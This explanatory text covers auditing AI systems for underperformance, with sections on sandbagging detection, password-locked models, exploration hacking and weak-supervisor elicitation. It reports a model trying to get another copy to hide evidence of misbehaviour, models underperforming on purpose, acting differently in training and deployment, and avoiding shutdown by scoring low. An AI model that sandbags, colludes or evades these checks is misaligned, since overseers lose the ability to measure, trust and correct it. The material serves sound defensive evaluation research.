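Most of these defences rely on someone knowing the true outcome. The auditor in Burnat and Davidson's simulation catches overstatements because she sees the true score in every round she checks. A real auditor needs a source that the operator doesn't control, such as court records, bank payments or her own survey of customers. She also has to match the data from that source to the cases in the log. For an insurer's claims, an independent source may be hard to find, because the insurer decides which claims get investigated.

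An auditor who works inside the company can watch the log being written, confirm that the model she tests is the one customers use, and investigate incidents that outsiders never hear about. METR considers such access increasingly important. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring caught these attempts. But if later models are caught less often, they may have become either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says that ruling out the second explanation requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a normal pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

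Access also makes the auditor dependent on the company. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. According to METR, both sides understood informally that the review was only to protect confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An auditor with inside access needs a contractual right to publish unfavourable conclusions, even if the evidence behind them stays confidential.

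## Finding out why a system falls short

Regret measures how much better a simple rule would have done, but doesn't explain why the system did worse. Suppose the rule "investigate every claim above $10,000" beats an insurer's system by five points. The system may be unable to tell false claims from honest ones, or it may pursue a different goal from the one the auditor scored. It may misjudge probabilities or rely on patterns that no longer hold. It could also be *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability.

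| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Retrain on half the audited cases and score the other half | The gap remains |
| Wrong objective | Change the payoff | Regret vanishes under another plausible payoff, and the system's probabilities are right |
| Poor calibration | Break regret down by action and compare probabilities with outcomes | The probabilities are wrong for the actions that lose most |
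| Stale data | Break regret down by group and period | The gap is recent or confined to new kinds of case, and retraining on recent cases closes it |
| Sandbagging | *Elicitation*, which means trying to bring out the system's full ability with better instructions or a little training | A few examples produce a gain too large for them to have taught |

Retraining a system on correct answers can close a gap with almost any of these causes, including a bad objective or an outdated pattern, so improvement alone usually doesn't identify the cause. But if thousands of correct answers don't help, the system probably lacks the ability or the information it needs. Improvement is more informative when it takes very few examples. Ten examples can't teach a system to read medical reports, so a large gain from ten suggests that it could already read them.

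### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals can look the same

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) starts from the standard theory of choice, in which an action depends on beliefs about what is likely and preferences about outcomes. Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same action. Suppose paying a false claim costs an insurer $2,000, and an investigation costs $200 and always exposes a false claim. Investigating is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 10 percent, but the system investigates only when the true chance is above 20 percent. It may estimate every chance at half its true value, or it may treat an investigation as costing $400, and its decisions would be the same in either case.

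*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that when false beliefs are possible, a few observed actions often fail to identify an agent's preferences. In the insurance example, even a million observed actions wouldn't be enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer the weight a decision-maker gives to different mistakes, but it assumes that the decision-maker minimises expected loss. An auditor who also assumed that the system's probabilities were correct would conclude that it gave the wrong weight to some mistakes, even if the error was actually in its probabilities.

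Recorded probabilities can settle the question. If 20 percent of the claims that the system rated at 10 percent turn out to be false, its probabilities are wrong. If the operator didn't record them, it can rerun the system with a stated investigation cost of $100. A system with a fixed cost of $400 will carry on as before, while one that halves every probability will start investigating at a true chance of 10 percent. (So will a system that doubles whatever cost it receives, so this test can't rule out every wrong objective.)

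### Which change made the data stale

A system trained on old data can perform poorly because the cases it receives have changed or because the right answers for the same cases have changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures these effects separately, since they need different remedies. It also separates out cases that were rare or absent in the training data, for which the operator may have to collect new examples.

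Suppose three-quarters of last year's claims were small, and the system got 90 percent of small claims and 70 percent of large ones right, for an overall accuracy of 85 percent. This year half the claims are small, and accuracy on large claims has dropped to 60 percent, so overall accuracy is 75 percent. With this year's mix and last year's accuracy rates, the system would have scored 80 percent, so the new mix seems to explain 5 of the 10 lost points. But with last year's mix and this year's accuracy rates, it would have scored 82.5 percent, so the drop in accuracy on large claims seems to explain 2.5 points and the new mix the other 7.5.

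*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) resolves this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. Here it attributes 6.25 points to the mix and 3.75 to the lower accuracy on large claims. An auditor can split a rise in regret the same way by applying the method to the benchmark's lead over the system instead of to accuracy.

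### A simple rule sets only a floor

Sandbagging is harder to diagnose because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, it is judged against the system's ability, which may be unknown. A system that does worse than a simple rule has fallen short regardless of its ability, but a system that does better than the rule may still be sandbagging.

A system that could score 95 percent but delivers 72 percent passes against a simple rule that gets 70 percent of cases right. Its regret is −0.02, although it scores 23 points below its ability. A capable system can therefore sandbag without failing the comparison, as long as it scores above the rule. The log may provide a clue if the system does much better in live use than on a test with similar cases, because the live results show that it had the ability.

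A score far below chance can also suggest that a system is deliberately doing badly. Neuropsychologists have long used multiple-choice tests to catch patients who fake memory loss. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions gets about 25 right, and only about one guesser in a thousand gets 12 or fewer. A patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this idea on small language models told to do badly, but the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

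*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one such model, Llama-3-8B, gave options E and F in 58 percent of its answers. An auditor could notice this by counting how often the system took each action. Measuring swap regret might miss it, because replacing every E with another letter gains nothing if the right answers are spread evenly over the options. Neither method would catch a system that scores a believable 72 percent with no unusual pattern.

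### Ten methods in an auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reported how well ten detection methods worked against people trying to defeat them. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged. These two did worse on at least one task unless the input contained a password, so the researchers could prove that the models had the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues had introduced such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study when training can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

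A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models. The five tasks covered reasoning, programming, science questions, computer security and noughts and crosses. The blue team could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew was honest. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for each sandbagger and 50 percent or less for each honest model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

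| Method | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Looked for suspicious mistakes in the answers | Missed one sandbagger and raised false alarms |
| Prompting | Tried other instructions and looked for higher scores | Honest models often gained as much as sandbaggers |
| User personas | Had the model write the user's messages and looked for admissions | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than honest models |
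| Deception probes | Looked for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity | Pointed to one sandbagger but also raised false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | Did the same with signs learned from a model told to do badly | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing* | Added random noise to the model and looked for higher scores | Small and inconsistent differences |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Broke internal activity down into recognisable features | Some suspicious features, but of uncertain value |
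| Training on the same task | Trained the model on one correct demonstration | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but some honest models improved too |
| Training on another task | Looked for gains on tasks outside the training | Worked only on the model that sandbagged broadly |
| Anti-refusal training | Trained the model to stop refusing requests | No improvement |

\* Tried only after the game, when the testers knew which models were sandbagging.

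In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It gave each of the three honest models more than a 90 percent chance of sandbagging, and the only model it declared fit for deployment was a sandbagger.

One of the falsely accused models was a copy of the trusted comparison model, altered only to look larger. The team gave it a 95 percent chance of sandbagging, partly because they expected a larger model to do better. A mistaken belief about what a system should be able to do can therefore lead auditors to suspect sandbagging.

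In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training the sandbagger it had previously missed on one correct demonstration, written by a stronger model, raised that model's scores sharply, and the team put the chance that it was sandbagging at 96 percent. The team ran out of time to train the other sandbagger on the one task where it underperformed, and wrongly cleared it. The team correctly cleared one honest model, so in total it classified two of the five models correctly.

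Later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging. Training also raised an honest model's score by 10 points on science questions, and the trusted model's by the same amount on a set of reasoning tasks. An auditor who sees a 10-point gain therefore can't tell whether a system was sandbagging or hadn't been trained well for the task.

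The game used ten models, including five from a trial round, and one blue team, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. Its sandbaggers may also be unusual, because the red team trained the behaviour into them directly. A model that has to work out when to underperform might reveal its reasoning, or it might resist elicitation better.

Other research also suggests caution about methods that inspect a model or its text. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* presented fuzzing, which adds noise to a model, as a promising way to detect sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, the best score with noise was on average 9 percent above normal on tasks where models were sandbagging and 4 percent above on tasks where they did well. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a lie detector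 that caught 89 percent of deceptive answers when different models had written the honest and deceptive ones. It caught only 2 percent when the same model had written both, because it had learned to recognise the models instead of the deception. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes work differently from model to model and carry over poorly between kinds of deception.

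### Recovering performance with weak supervisors

Training a model on correct answers requires a supervisor who has them. In a 2026 experiment described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, Ryd and colleagues studied what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the model. A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90 percent of cases when instructed to. A blue team then tried to restore its performance in mathematics, science and programming, using ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B.

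| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating the very weak supervisor's answers | Only 40% in mathematics |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Usually no real gain |
| Imitation of a supervisor, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with the very weak supervisor |

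Reinforcement learning rewards a model's better attempts, so it can't help a model that never attempts a correct answer. Researchers call it *exploration hacking* when a model does this deliberately. When a weak supervisor gave the rewards, the model also learned to write convincing wrong answers. Imitation broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward.

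The method works only if the model can't distinguish training from deployment. Otherwise it can cooperate during training and sandbag again afterwards. When the researchers gave the model clues about whether it was in training or deployment, recovery with the very weak supervisor fell from 88 to 36 percent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 percent in science. An operator who retrains a system to diagnose it should therefore use the same prompts, formats and settings as in live use, and measure the gain on live cases.

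The Decoder adds that the tasks were short and that sandbagging trained this way may be shallower than sandbagging a model develops by itself. Recovery rates may therefore be lower on long projects, where a model has more opportunities to underperform.

### A test that uses only the scores

An outside auditor often can't train a system or see inside it. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses only the sequence of scores. It applies to safety evaluations in which a high score means a dangerous ability.

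In their model, an agent faces 50 tasks and chooses one of five actions in each. The actions have average danger scores from 2.4 to 78.4, and the agent prefers high scores. If its running total reaches a threshold, the testers shut it down or retrain it and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays below the threshold, it can act freely for a further period. This is a variant of the *survival bandit*, a problem in which a player choosing among uncertain rewards must stop if its total crosses a limit. The value of the agent's best strategy is

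$$\text{expected reward during the test} + P(\text{survival}) \times T' \times 78.4,$$

where $T'$ is the number of free steps afterwards. The longer this period, the more the agent gains by choosing low-scoring actions during the test.

The auditor calculates how probable the observed scores would be for this strategic agent, the sandbagger, and for an incompetent agent that always takes the weakest action. As a simplified example, suppose that on each task the sandbagger has a 20 percent chance of scoring 70 and a 60 percent chance of scoring 0, while the incompetent agent has a 1 percent chance of scoring 70 and a 90 percent chance of scoring 0. Two 70s and eight 0s are then about 16 times as likely from the sandbagger, because $(0.20/0.01)^2 \times (0.60/0.90)^8 \approx 16$.

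In simulations with 10,000 score sequences for each type of agent, the test distinguished them almost perfectly when the threshold was 500. With a threshold of 100, it was almost useless when the free period was long enough. The weakest action alone would produce an average total of 120 over 50 tasks, so a sandbagger has little choice but to behave like the incompetent agent to survive. Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict the test is and how long they might later act freely.

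The test requires the auditor to know the possible actions, their score distributions and the strategies of both agents. Auditors of real systems don't have this information, and many honest systems are neither fully capable nor completely incompetent. An agent that knew about the test could also sandbag in a way the test wouldn't detect. The result is useful mainly for showing that a stricter pass mark can make sandbagging harder to detect.

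### A higher floor from a trusted model

An auditor can reduce the room for sandbagging by using a stronger benchmark. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, suggests letting a trusted model attempt a task several times and taking the best attempt. Researchers would use the result to estimate the least exploration that another model should manage during training, so that they can detect exploration hacking. An auditor would be extending the idea by applying it to finished decisions. If the best of the trusted model's attempts is right in 90 percent of cases, the system that is right in 72 percent has a regret of 0.18 and no longer passes.

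The gain from repeated attempts depends on why the trusted model fails. If it has a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt in every case, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time. If it always solves the same 60 percent of cases and never solves the rest, further attempts add nothing.

There must also be a way to recognise the best attempt without the recorded outcome, such as a program that tests computer code. Otherwise the benchmark is unfair. For example, someone who guesses at random four times on a yes-or-no question is right at least once 94 percent of the time, but doesn't know which guess to use. Even a fair benchmark of this kind is only a floor, because the audited system may be able to do more than the trusted model.

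### Does the motive matter?

One hopeful hypothesis is that existing training methods can almost always get a model to do what it is capable of, as long as people can check the result and the model is not vastly more intelligent than they are. This would cover most of what a regret audit measures, since the auditor has to be able to score the outcomes. The argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the ability, and people can use the check to identify which behavior to reinforce. The main objection is that if the model never succeeds and nobody can demonstrate the task, there is no successful behavior to reinforce.

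The experiments support a narrower version of the claim, for tasks that people or other models can already demonstrate. One correct answer was enough in the auditing game, and ten were usually enough in the experiments by Ryd and colleagues. Reinforcement learning alone usually failed even though the tasks had checkable answers, which suggests that the objection is serious.

Another view is that underperformance matters whether or not it is deliberate. An insurer loses the same money whether its system is sandbagging, badly trained or out of date, and a safety test that underestimates a model is equally misleading in each case. Methods for detecting deception will miss the other causes. It therefore makes sense to measure the shortfall and try to remove it before looking for intent, especially as eliciting a model's full performance has so far worked better than detecting sandbagging.

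Whether a system underperformed on purpose still affects what the operator should do next. An outdated system may need only retraining. But AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, so a system that sandbagged on one task needs checking on others, even after retraining has restored its score.
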